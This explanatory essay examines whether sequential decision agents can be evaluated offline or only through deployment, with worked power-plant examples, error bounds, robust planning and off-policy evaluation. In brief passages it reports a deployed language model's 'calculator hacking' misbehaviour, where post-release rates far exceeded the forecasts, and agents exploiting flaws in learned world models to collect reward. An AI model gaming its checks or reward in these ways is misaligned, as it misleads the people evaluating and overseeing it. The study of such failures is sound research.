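# Why sequential decision systems can only be fully evaluated by deploying them, and what offline testing misses

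## The claim that agents must be deployed to be evaluated

A sequential decision system, or agent, is a computer system that chooses a series of actions, each of which affects the situations it faces later. Examples include self-driving cars, software that balances a power grid, software that picks videos for the same viewer month after month, and language models that work through tasks by issuing commands to other programs. People who build or buy an agent want to know how it will behave before it can do any damage, but it is not obvious how much they can learn by testing it outside the setting where it will be used.

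The difficulty is milder for a classifier, such as a program that labels machine parts in photographs as sound or faulty. Its developers keep back a few thousand photographs with known labels, run the program on them and count the mistakes. The program's label for one photograph does not affect the next photograph, so developers can use the same test set for every program. If the test photographs resemble those from the factory floor, the error rate on the test should be close to the error rate in the factory.

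An agent's actions help determine its inputs. A car that drifts half a metre to the left has a different view a second later than if it had stayed on course. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, illustrate this loop with a thermostat, which reads the temperature, switches on the furnace and so changes its next reading. A recording of a careful human driver contains the situations that careful driving leads to, and may contain none of those the agent would get itself into.

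### States, actions and value

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process, which has four parts: a set of states (the situations that can occur), a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the immediate payoff. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The four parts, as developers specify them, make up the environment model.

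A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. The horizon is the number of decisions in one episode, and it may be infinite. The value of a policy in a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there to the horizon:

V^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, π(s), s′) V^π(s′)

The first term is the reward for the current action. The sum averages the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less and the total stays finite over an infinite horizon.

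*Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) uses a power plant as an example. The state records the current price of power, each neighbourhood's demand and whether the plant is meeting it. The plant can raise or lower the price and cut off any combination of neighbourhoods. The transition function describes how demand responds to price, and the reward function penalises outages, overcharging and surplus power.

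In an invented example of choosing an action with the formula, demand exceeds capacity, the plant has one decision left, and γ is 1. Raising the price has an immediate reward of −5 and, under the model, a 90% chance of reducing demand enough to prevent an outage. An outage has a reward of −100. The value of raising the price is therefore −5 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = −15. Cutting off one neighbourhood has a certain reward of −30, so the best policy under this model is to raise the price.

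### The argument for deployment

The computer scientists Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett argue that developers cannot fully evaluate an agent without deploying it. They make this argument in a paper that compares research on fair prediction with research on ethical behaviour in agents.

The argument starts from how planners work. A planner is a program that computes a policy from a model of the environment, often with a proof that no other policy earns more expected reward. That proof applies only to the model, so it doesn't guarantee how well the policy will perform in the real world.

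The model may also be wrong. Developers build it from their beliefs about states, probabilities and payoffs, often before any data exist, and Nashed and colleagues regard its faithfulness to the real world as the most fallible assumption involved. Suppose the true chance of demand falling after a price rise is 60%. Raising the price is then worth −45, and the plant should have cut off the neighbourhood, even though the planner made no arithmetic error.

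They argue that such errors come to light only when the agent acts, changes its surroundings and meets the states that result. The only way to get data on what happens when a particular plant follows a particular policy is to run the policy in that plant. They conclude that deployment is the only systematic way to understand harmful outcomes, and that it is expensive, slow and often unsafe. It is expensive partly because a policy is usually one part of a larger system. One can compare two policies for a truck-loading robot by counting the boxes each one loads, but this requires a working robot and a truck.

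I̶t̶ does not follow from a wrong model, however, that only deployment can expose it.

The plant's old billing records may show how customers responded to earlier price rises, and an analyst could get the 60% figure from them without touching the grid. Nashed and colleagues accept that developers can refine a transition function with data, but say the relevant data are generally missing. Whether the agent must be deployed to be evaluated therefore depends on what the records contain. Their paper reports no experiment on this question, and they write that they know of no rigorous empirical research on the harms of deployed agents. They explain why errors could stay hidden but don't measure how many do.

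The idea predates Lambert and colleagues' paper. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, a blog post on reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial and error), describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which developers learn whether an agent achieves the desired outcome only after watching it in its deployed environment. Lambert and colleagues probably make the best case for the idea. A news recommender that maximises clicks may change how editors write headlines. Data from before its launch would not include the headlines editors wrote in response to it, and a designer would have had to guess that the model should include editors.

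The argument applies only partly to language-model agents. Many of them have no written transition function, so the point about proofs that hold for a model does not apply to them. The point about feedback still applies, because their commands change what they read next.

### Three claims under one heading

Nashed and colleagues head their key passage with the claim that these systems "must be deployed to fully evaluate them". In the text below, they write that a model's shortcomings are "nearly impossible to uncover" without an agent operating in the real world. "Must" and "nearly impossible" are different claims, and "fully" adds a third. They are worth separating because different evidence bears on each.

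Read as a matter of principle, the claim is that no amount of offline data can settle how an agent will perform. Two worlds could match in everything anyone has recorded but differ in what follows an action that nobody has yet taken. A policy that takes that action would have a different value in each world, and no analysis of the records could tell the worlds apart. This argument is sound, but it applies only where the records don't cover what the agent would do and no well-founded assumptions fill the gap.

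In its practical form, the claim is one of degree: offline tests miss a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over 100 experts, takes this view of general-purpose AI and holds that benchmark scores do not reliably predict real-world behaviour. In one of its examples, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. The report concludes that some harms surface only in deployment. That inference seems hasty, because if researchers can measure the difference between two versions of a model, a better offline test might catch it too. Failures of the tests now in use are weaker evidence that deployment is necessary than failures of the best available tests would be.

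On the completeness reading, the claim is that no offline test finds everything, which hardly anyone would deny. The same report says that testing before release cannot anticipate all failure modes, given the variety of uses, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that developers should keep reassessing an agent while it operates, instead of treating validation as a one-time approval. But a month of deployment on one city's roads does not find everything either, so incompleteness alone is no reason to prefer deployment. The argument for deployment also needs evidence that it finds important things that cheaper tests miss.

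### Substitutes that the critics accept

Nashed and colleagues still see a use for offline tests. They list several "proxy measures", all of which a developer can apply to the power plant before it cuts off any customers.

The simplest offline test is a spot check, in which developers look up what the policy does in states where its goals conflict and judge whether the choice is sensible. A more methodical test is to compute the probability of reaching a bad state, such as a given neighbourhood losing power within the next year. This catches some errors, but people find it hard to list all the bad states in advance and have poor intuitions about whether a given probability is too high. Developers can also simulate the policy many times to see how much its performance varies, or change the transition function to see, for example, how the policy would perform if customers were less sensitive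 to price than modelled.

Spot checks and computed probabilities depend on the environment model being correct, and so do simulated runs if the simulator only runs that model. If the model's figure for the response to price is wrong, the computed risk of an outage is wrong too. Varying the transition function reduces this dependence, but only within the range the developer thinks to try. It would reveal the problem with the 90% figure, but not that some neighbourhoods have backup generators if the model has no variable for them.

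### A ladder of tests

An offline test is any test in which the agent's actions do not affect the real environment. Deployment means running the agent, at any scale, so that its actions affect that environment. Several kinds of test fall between a calculation on paper and a full release, and each replaces some assumption with something real.

| Test | What is real | What the tester assumes |
|---|---|---|
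| Calculation on the environment model | The policy | The states, transitions and rewards |
| Score on recorded data | Past situations, and the results of the actions taken in them | The agent would meet similar situations, and the score tracks good outcomes |
| Simulator that replays recorded surroundings | The opening scene and the recorded movements of others | Others would have moved in the same way whatever the agent did |
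| Simulator whose surroundings react | The agent's software, and often the opening scene | How everything responds to the agent |
| Physical equipment in simulated surroundings | The equipment, from a control computer to a whole car | Whatever the simulator still supplies |
| Limited deployment | The environment and its responses | These users, places and weeks stand for the rest |
| Full deployment | Everything the agent meets | The operators measure what matters, and conditions will last |

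Scores on recorded data usually come from open-loop tests, in which the tester fixes the situations in advance and scores each action separately. In a closed-loop test, the agent's own actions produce the next situation. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024) presents nuPlan, a driving benchmark that includes both kinds of test and is built on 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities. In its open-loop test, the simulated car follows the recorded path whatever the planner proposes, and the planner earns points for proposals close to what the human did. In the closed-loop test, the planner's proposals steer the car.

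Off-policy evaluation uses records of an old policy to estimate how much reward a new one would earn. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, note that this becomes harder the more the two policies, and the states they lead to, differ.

Something like the open-loop test exists for chatbots too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older OpenAI model, kept each one up to a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. The situations are therefore fixed, and they call the method a single-turn approximation that may not reproduce the state of the model's tools or the way user and model adapt to each other. Their forecasts of how often misbehaviour would occur were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after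 release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It put the rate of a trick known as calculator hacking at 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the test environment and the real one.

Closed-loop simulation also relies on assumptions. If the other cars in a simulator replay a recording, they cannot brake for an agent that does something the human driver did not. *NuPlan* (2021), an earlier paper on the benchmark, cites work in which this failure to react caused the vast majority of interventions in simulation. The later version therefore has other vehicles follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, but it still replays pedestrians and cyclists because their behaviour is hard to model. Testers can therefore learn little from it about how an agent interacts with pedestrians.

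Engineers can also combine real equipment with simulation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, describe tests in which a real control computer receives simulated inputs and tests in which a real car drives among virtual traffic. They warn that the usual names for these set-ups do not make clear which parts are real, and they break each experiment into six components, including the road, other road users and the sensors. A simulator that is easier than reality gives engineers false confidence, while one that is harder produces false alarms, so they spend time on faults the car does not have.

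Many tasks lack an intermediate test between offline evaluation and deployment. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that good simulators are rare for real systems. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of agents already at work in organisations, reports that 75% of the teams in its case studies evaluated without a benchmark set. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users. This shows how common testing by deployment has become, but not that offline tests would have been inadequate for these teams. Releasing an agent in stages limits exposure to its mistakes during deployment. Operators can record a deployed agent's reward immediately, but that reward will not reflect any harm the reward function leaves out.

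The word "online" causes confusion in this literature because it often covers tests run in a simulator. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) uses it for any closed-loop test, and notes that most such testing relies on simulators because real trials are expensive, slow and often dangerous. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) counts runs in CARLA, a driving simulator, as online, but adds trials with a small remote-controlled car. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) reports a weak correlation between offline scores and online success, while *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports a strong one for the component that detects objects. Neither of these last two studies tested on a real road. A weak correlation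 with simulator results counts against open-loop scores, but doesn't show how well the simulator itself predicts what a car will do in traffic.

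## Why a policy that is optimal for its model can fail in the world

A proof that a policy is optimal is a proof about an equation. Under the best policy, the value of every state satisfies

V*(s) = max_a [R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′)]

This is the earlier formula for the value of a policy, except that the agent now takes the best available action in each state. With γ below 1, a planner can solve the equation by starting from any guess at the values and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until they converge. No policy earns more expected reward than one that takes the maximising action in every state.

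The proof lets designers rule out a planning error when an agent with an exactly solved model behaves badly, so they can look for the fault in the model. But the designers supplied everything on the right-hand side: the actions the planner maximizes over, the states it sums over, and the estimates of how likely each outcome is and how much it matters.

### Three faults in a power plant's model

In Nashed and colleagues' example, a power plant can fail because the model has a wrong probability, a missing state or action, or a reward that omits a harm.

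A policy that is optimal for its model can lose money in the world if the model has a probability wrong. In an invented example, a power plant can leave its price alone, which earns nothing extra, or cut it, which earns an extra 10 a day from additional sales. The lower price also raises demand, which can cause an overload that costs 500. The designers guess that the chance of an overload at the lower price is 1% a day. The expected gain from cutting the price is then 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 5 a day, so the optimal policy under the model is to cut it. If the true chance is 5%, the same policy has an expected loss of 15 a day, since 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15.

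No check inside the model would expose this error. The proof of optimality is valid, and in a thousand simulated years, overloads would occur on about 1% of days and the average gain would be close to 5. The model puts the chance of at least one overload in a month at 26% (1 − 0.99^30), while the real figure is 79%. The plant's records don't help either, because it has never cut its price.

Running the plant at the lower price would reveal the error, but perhaps not quickly. The first overload would take 20 days on average, and a single overload in the first month would be only weak evidence of the error, since the designers already thought there was a one-in-four chance of that.

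Missing states and actions are harder to notice, because the model has no number for them that anyone could check. Nashed and colleagues imagine a plant whose designers let it charge only a high price or a low one. On some days a normal price would be enough to prevent an outage, but the planner chooses the high price and customers pay more than they need to. Similarly, if the designers treat two neighbourhoods as one, the plant has to cut off both when cutting off one would have been enough.

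Designers often leave variables out of a model deliberately, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Suppose a plant serves five neighbourhoods and has three possible prices. If each neighbourhood has ten levels of demand and either has power or doesn't, there are 3 × 20^5 = 9.6 million states, even without counting the plant's batteries. Adding one more yes-or-no variable per neighbourhood, such as whether its backup generators have fuel, multiplies this by 32, to about 307 million. Nashed and colleagues call the choice of variables something of a "dark art", and observe that designers seldom write down their reasons. A reviewer may therefore have no record of what the model lacks.

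The reward function can be wrong even when the transition function is exactly right. Suppose one neighbourhood has the highest chance of a shortage, and the plant cuts it off most often for that reason. Nashed and colleagues point out that the shortage may itself result from years of neglected infrastructure, and that the neglect may correlate with the residents' race. A reward function that only counts outages scores ten outages in one neighbourhood the same as one outage in each of ten neighbourhoods. It also puts every outcome on a single scale, so enough revenue can always outweigh an outage.

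Deployment has less of an advantage in this last case, because the reward recorded at the running plant also omits the harm. Operators would see the pattern if they thought to count outages by neighbourhood, but designers could have found it before release by doing the same count in a simulation, since the transition function was right.

### How much a small error can cost

In the price example the error in the probability was large. Smaller errors can also do damage if the agent makes many decisions, and a result called the simulation lemma limits how much. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on how agents should explore. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it with its constants, for rewards between 0 and 1:

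|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V is a policy's value in the real world, and V̂ is its value in the model. ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward of any state. ε_T is the largest error in the transition probabilities, measured as an L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities of all possible next states. If the designers put the chance of an overload at 1% and it is really 5%, the probabilities of an overload and of no overload are each off by 0.04, so the distance is 0.08.

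A much better model might have exactly correct rewards and an ε_T of 0.01, so that it never puts more than half a percentage point of probability in the wrong place. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, and the bound on the error is 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.01²) = 49.5, or about half the highest possible value.

The bound is so high because the horizon is long. Researchers call 1 / (1 − γ) the effective horizon, since rewards much further ahead than that count for little. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the bound grows with the square of this horizon. With a longer horizon, there are more steps at which the model can be wrong, and each mistake can affect more later reward. With γ at 0.9 and the same model error, the bound is only 0.45 out of a possible 10.

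Lobel and Parr show that the classic bound is too pessimistic. Its proof lets the model misplace another half a point of probability at every step without limit, so that in the end it has misplaced more probability than exists. With ε_T at 0.03 the formula gives 148.5, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 100. They instead keep track of how much probability the model and the world still have in common after each step, and get

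|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

With the same numbers as before, this comes to 33.1. They also prove that nobody can improve on it, by constructing two worlds whose values differ by exactly this amount. In the first, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step. In the second, it also has a 0.5% chance at each step of falling permanently into a state with no reward. The first world is worth 100 to the agent and the second 66.9. A designer who modeled the first world when the second was the real one would have missed a rare but permanent breakdown.

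The bound of 33.1 covers the worst pair of worlds that are this close together, and most pairs differ by less. If the model moves probability to a state that is nearly as good as the correct one, the error has almost no effect. Developers also can't use the bound to certify a real agent, because they would need to know ε_T, the largest error anywhere in the model, including its errors about actions nobody has tried. The survey also gives a second version of the lemma, with one term for the learned model's error and another for how far the policy under test departs from the policy that collected the data. This version ties the error to data that developers have, but the second term is largest for the policies that differ most from past practice.

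The lemma compares how one policy performs in the model and in the real world. A planner also uses the model to choose the policy, and Lobel and Parr show that this doubles the possible loss. The model can underestimate the value of the policy that is really best by up to 33.1 and overestimate the value of the planner's choice by the same amount. Since further mathematics will not reduce these numbers, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement has to come from changing what engineers train a simulator to get right.

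### Why planners find the errors in their models

If the designers of the power plant had guessed 9% instead of 1%, they would still have missed the true figure of 5% by four percentage points, but the error would have done no harm because the planner would have correctly left the price alone. A planner is more likely to choose an action when an error makes that action look better than it is.

Decision analysts call a general form of this the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) proves that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so the chosen option will fall short of its estimate by an average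 of 0.85. With thirty options, the average shortfall is about 2.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report an average disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for the first case because of an error in the simulation.

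A planner chooses among far more than thirty policies. With twenty states and two actions, there are already about a million. Smith and Winkler's numbers don't carry over directly to that case, because all the estimates come from the same model and share its errors. But the effect has the same direction even when errors aren't independent, as long as the estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards what the analyst believed beforehand, and moves noisier estimates further. This removes the expected disappointment if those prior beliefs are sound. An engineer who knew that price cuts at similar plants usually lose money would discount a predicted gain of 5.

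In reinforcement learning, this problem is called model exploitation. Many developers have an agent learn a model of its environment (often called a world model) from data, then train its policy inside that model because this is cheaper than acting in the real world. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a simulated maze where the learned model wrongly lets the agent pass through a wall. The policy takes this shortcut, which earns a high reward in the model but fails in the actual maze. *RENEW* also counts as model exploitation the case of a robotaxi that kept driving with a pedestrian trapped underneath it. That seems to be a different fault, since the car had no representation of a person in that position and there is no sign that training had rewarded its policy for exploiting this gap.

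*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π has the higher value in the real world but π′ has the higher value in the model. Someone using the model to choose between them would pick the worse one. The main theorem applies to agents whose probability of taking each action can vary continuously. For these agents, except in trivial cases where all policies are equally good, any model whose ranking of the policies differs from their real-world ranking reverses the order of at least one pair.

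The proof uses small changes to a policy. If the two rankings differ, some small change raises the policy's value in the model and lowers it in the world, and the policies before and after that change are the reversed pair. The theorem also holds for policies that are close to optimal, so considering only those doesn't rule out a reversal.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the reversal may be tiny. The paper itself concedes that small and rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. It therefore asks how far ahead an agent can plan before a reversal of more than some tolerated size ε becomes possible, and gives this "safe horizon" as

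H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

where δ is half the L1 distance. With half a percentage point of misplaced probability (δ = 0.005) and a tolerance of one step's maximum reward (ε = 1), the safe horizon is about 15 steps. At an effective horizon of 100 steps, the theorem rules out only reversals larger than 33.1, the same number as in Lobel and Parr's bound.

A short horizon can keep the problem small in practice too. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that plans a few steps ahead in a learned model and replans after every step. Over thirty test episodes of swinging up a jointed pendulum, the reward the agent predicted was close to the reward it earned. The paper suggests that the short horizon and the replanning explain this. This is only one task, and the earned rewards came from a simulator, but the result shows that an optimiser does not always find a serious error to exploit.

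### Accurate models that give bad policies

Testing a model's predictions before planning with it can be a poor guide to how well the resulting controller will perform. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a running robot called the half-cheetah, both in simulation. They scored each model by how much probability it had assigned to what really happened next, then measured the reward that a controller earned with that model. Controllers tended to earn more with higher-scoring models when the scores came from data on expert runs, but there was no clear relationship when the scores came from data spread over the full range of states.

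The researchers then tried to make a good model worse for control without lowering its accuracy score. They started with a pole-balancing model with which the controller earned a reward of 176. An optimiser adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to reduce the reward, with a large penalty if the accuracy score fell. The reward dropped to 98, while the accuracy score improved slightly. The planned actions looked much the same as before except at one moment, when a small error in the model led to a bad decision.

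An optimiser had to search for that model, so the experiment shows that the problem can happen but not how often. The comparison across thousands of ordinary models is better evidence that it arises without anyone looking for it. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys attempts to solve the problem and reports that predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the resulting actions.

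A model needs to be accurate where it affects decisions, and a score averaged over many states doesn't measure that. Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight in training to states close to the best route through the task. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires already knowing the best route, which developers usually build the model to find. These experiments revealed the bad models by running the controller in a simulator, without a real cart or robot, so they are evidence against relying on accuracy scores but not against closed-loop offline tests.

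### An optimal controller with no safety margin

Control engineers ran into a version of the problem decades earlier. In the 1960s and 1970s they developed linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a method for computing the best controller for a system with linear dynamics and random noise when the penalty for an error grows with its square. One part of the controller estimates the state of the system from noisy measurements, and the other chooses the action.

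When a controller can observe the full state directly, the optimal design is guaranteed to tolerate some error in the model. For example, it keeps the system stable even if a motor has only slightly more than half the effect that the model assumes. In 1978 the control engineer John Doyle showed with a counterexample that LQG controllers, which have to estimate the state, have no such guarantee.

His example is a small unstable system with two state variables and one control input. Let m be the real strength of the control input divided by its modelled strength, so that m = 1 if the model is right. Let q be the designer's penalty for letting the state drift, and let σ be the intensity of the noise. The controlled system can be stable only if

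1 + (1 − m) d f > 0, where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

So m must stay below 1 + 1/(df). With q and σ both at 60, f and d are both 10, so a motor 1% stronger than the model assumes makes the system unstable. Larger values of q and σ shrink the margin toward zero, and even the smallest values leave a margin of only about 6%.

In each of these cases, the controller is optimal for its model, but optimality does not guarantee tolerance for error. Doyle concluded that engineers need to test the margins of each design, which they can do by calculation. His result undermines trust in optimality, but it also shows that offline analysis can find a fragile policy before anyone builds it.

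### Planning for a model that may be wrong

Designers have several ways to allow for errors in their models. The simplest is sensitivity analysis, the earlier test of varying the transition function. In the power-plant example, the daily gain from cutting the price is 10 − 500p, where p is the chance of an overload. The gain falls to zero when p is 2%, so the designers only need to know whether p could be above 2%. An engineer at a plant that has cut its prices might be able to tell them. This is a good answer to the claim that only deployment exposes a bad model.

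But if the designers are confident in their guess and vary p only from 0.5% to 1.5%, the calculated gain stays between 2.5 and 7.5 a day, so they trust a policy that will lose money.

Robust Markov decision processes build this kind of doubt into the planning. As Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) explain in a survey of the field, the designers replace the single transition function with a set of possible ones, the uncertainty set. The planner then looks for the policy with the best worst case:

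max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} V_P^π

Here 𝒫 is the uncertainty set and V_P^π is the value of policy π if P is the true transition function. If the designers of the power plant allow for any p up to 1.5%, cutting the price gains 2.5 a day in the worst case, so the robust policy cuts it. If they allow for any p up to 3%, cutting the price loses 5 a day in the worst case, so the robust policy leaves it unchanged. That decision is right, but only by luck, because the true p is 5% and the guarantee covers only transition functions in 𝒫.

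Designers can also derive the set from data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* (2026) describes it as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the dataset. But if nobody has taken an action, the data don't rule out any transition probabilities for it. If p could be anything from 0 to 100%, the worst case for cutting the price is a loss of 490 a day. The robust policy will therefore never cut the price, and the plant will never collect the data that might have narrowed the range. To narrow it, the designers have to assume something about p or try the lower price.

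Computation also limits the choice of set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that solving the problem for arbitrary sets is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Researchers therefore usually assume that the set is "rectangular", meaning that the worst case in one state does not depend on the worst case in another. For the power plant, the worst case could then have the same customers using much more power when the price falls but hardly any less when it rises. According to *Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (2018), such combinations can make policies highly conservative. The paper proposes sets in which a few shared factors determine all the probabilities, and shows how to solve the problem efficiently for these sets under a further assumption, but the designers then have to choose the right factors.

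The standard robust method addresses only one of the three faults in the power plant's model, the wrong probability. The definition in *Best-Effort Policies* keeps the states, actions and reward function fixed and lets only the transition function vary. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) goes further and assumes that designers know every possible result of an action and are unsure only of the probabilities. A normal price or a backup generator left off the list of actions is therefore missing from every version of the model. Planning for the worst case also can't correct a reward function that leaves out where the outages fall, because every version uses the same reward function.

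Developers who learn their models from data often take a related approach and keep the agent away from situations where the model is uncertain. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) lists several such methods, including MOReL, which discourages policies from entering uncertain regions, and MOPO, which reduces the reward there. Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that this also limits what the agent can do. The approach also relies on the model being uncertain where it is wrong. Developers often measure uncertainty by training several models and seeing where they disagree, but models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake and so show no disagreement.

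Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose repairing the model instead. A person watches two short sequences generated by the model and says which is more physically realistic, and the model learns from the answers. They ask about the places where the model is least certain. In a ten-by-ten maze, 1,600 such answers raised the share of transitions that the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%. In their first experiments, the answers came from a program that knew the true dynamics, so they were cleaner than a person's would be. The method needs no deployment, but it can correct only the mistakes that a person can see. A person would notice someone walking through a wall, but not a simulated power plant that overloads on 1% of days instead of 5%.

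Formal verification, the most rigorous of these methods, aims to prove that a system meets a written specification, but the proof depends on assumptions. In the NASA report *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) warn that violating one of these assumptions could invalidate any verification. They urge developers to write down all their assumptions about the environment, the rest of the system, the data and the learning algorithm. Suppose the specification for the power plant requires the chance of an overload in any month to be below 30%. The model gives 26%, so the plant passes, although the real chance is 79%.

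Van Wesel and Goodloe also discuss monitors, which check that a running system stays within its rules. A monitor could restore the old price as soon as the plant has two overloads within a month. If the true chance of an overload is 5% a day, the monitor would do so in the first 30 days about 45% of the time, compared with 4% if the designers' guess is right. The monitor doesn't need an accurate estimate of p, but it can detect the error only after the plant has cut its price and overloaded twice.

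## What recorded data can prove about a policy that has never run

The power plant had never cut its price, so its records could not be used to correct its designers' guess about overloads. Suppose the plant has now cut the price on some days and logged the results, and an analyst wants to know what it would earn by cutting the price every day. The analyst can use off-policy evaluation. The logging policy is the one that produced the data (here, occasional price cuts), and the target policy is the one the analyst wants to evaluate (here, a price cut every day).

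### Reweighting the log

Importance sampling, the most direct method, needs no model of the environment. The analyst gives more weight to logged episodes that the target policy would have produced more often than the logging policy, and less weight to the others.

Suppose the plant decided at random each morning whether to cut the price, with a 20% chance of doing so. Its log covers 1,000 days, including 200 with the lower price, 10 of which had an overload. Each lower-price day brought in an extra 10 from sales and each overload cost 500, so the total for the 200 days was 200 × 10 − 10 × 500 = −3,000. The target policy cuts the price with probability 1 and the logging policy did so with probability 0.2, so each of these days gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The other 800 days get a weight of 0. The weighted total is −15,000, or −15 a day over the 1,000 days, which is the true value of cutting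 the price every day.

The same idea works for episodes with many decisions. Let τ be an episode with states s_1, s_2, … and actions a_1, …, a_H, where H is the horizon. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the target policy picks action a in state s, and β(a|s) the same probability for the logging policy. Under the target policy, the episode has probability

P_π(τ) = P(s_1) × π(a_1|s_1) × T(s_1, a_1, s_2) × … × π(a_H|s_H) × T(s_H, a_H, s_{H+1})

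Under the logging policy, the formula has β in place of π. Dividing one by the other cancels the probability of the starting state and all the transition probabilities, and leaves the weight

w(τ) = [π(a_1|s_1) / β(a_1|s_1)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H) / β(a_H|s_H)]

With n logged episodes, the estimate is the average of each episode's total reward G times its weight:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ_i w(τ_i) G(τ_i)

The transition function cancels, so the analyst can't introduce error by estimating it badly. The method does require the logging probabilities, and β must be above zero wherever π is. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning it is right on average over all the logs the logging policy might have produced.

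### The cost of a long horizon

An unbiased estimate can still be useless if almost every logged episode gets a weight of zero. Suppose there are two actions, the logging policy picks between them by tossing a coin, and the target policy always picks one particular action in each state. At each step, the logged action matches the target's with probability 1/2. An episode of H steps gets a weight of 2^H if every action matches and 0 otherwise. On average, only one episode in 2^H matches, which is one in 1,048,576 when H = 20.

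Suppose the target policy always earns a total reward of exactly 1. An analyst with 1,000 logged episodes has about one chance in a thousand of having a match. The estimate is 0 without a match and 1,048,576 / 1,000, or about 1,049, with one. These estimates average 1 over many repeated datasets, but no single estimate is close to 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 105 million episodes.

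Running the target policy avoids this problem. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the average of 185 new episodes is within 0.1 of the true value with at least 95% probability, regardless of the horizon. But running those episodes exposes real customers to the policy before it has been evaluated.

The amount of data importance sampling needs also depends on how much the two policies differ. If the logging policy picks the target policy's action 90% of the time, about 12% of 20-step episodes match the target policy at every step. So importance sampling works much better for a small change to an existing policy than for a new one.

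*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes two common refinements. The step-wise version weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point, since later choices can't have affected it. The weighted version divides by the average weight in the log, so a single match in the example above would give an estimate of 1 instead of 1,049. The weighted version adds some bias, which disappears as the log grows, and it doesn't help when the log has no match.

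### Fitted values and other estimators

An analyst can instead use the log to fit a model of the environment and calculate the target policy's value in that model, or fit the values directly, working backwards from the last step. In the direct method, the analyst first predicts the final reward from the state and action, then uses those predictions to fit the step before, and so on. Both methods are regression estimators. They can combine pieces of different episodes, so they don't need any single episode to match the target policy throughout.

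Regression can be more accurate than importance sampling even for a single decision. Suppose an action always pays 10 and the logging policy takes it half the time. If the log contains the action on 55 days out of 100, importance sampling estimates the action's value as 55 × 2 × 10 / 100 = 11. Regression averages the rewards on those 55 days and gets exactly 10. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014) proves that for one-step problems with few actions, regression comes within a constant factor of the best achievable error, while importance sampling can be arbitrarily worse.

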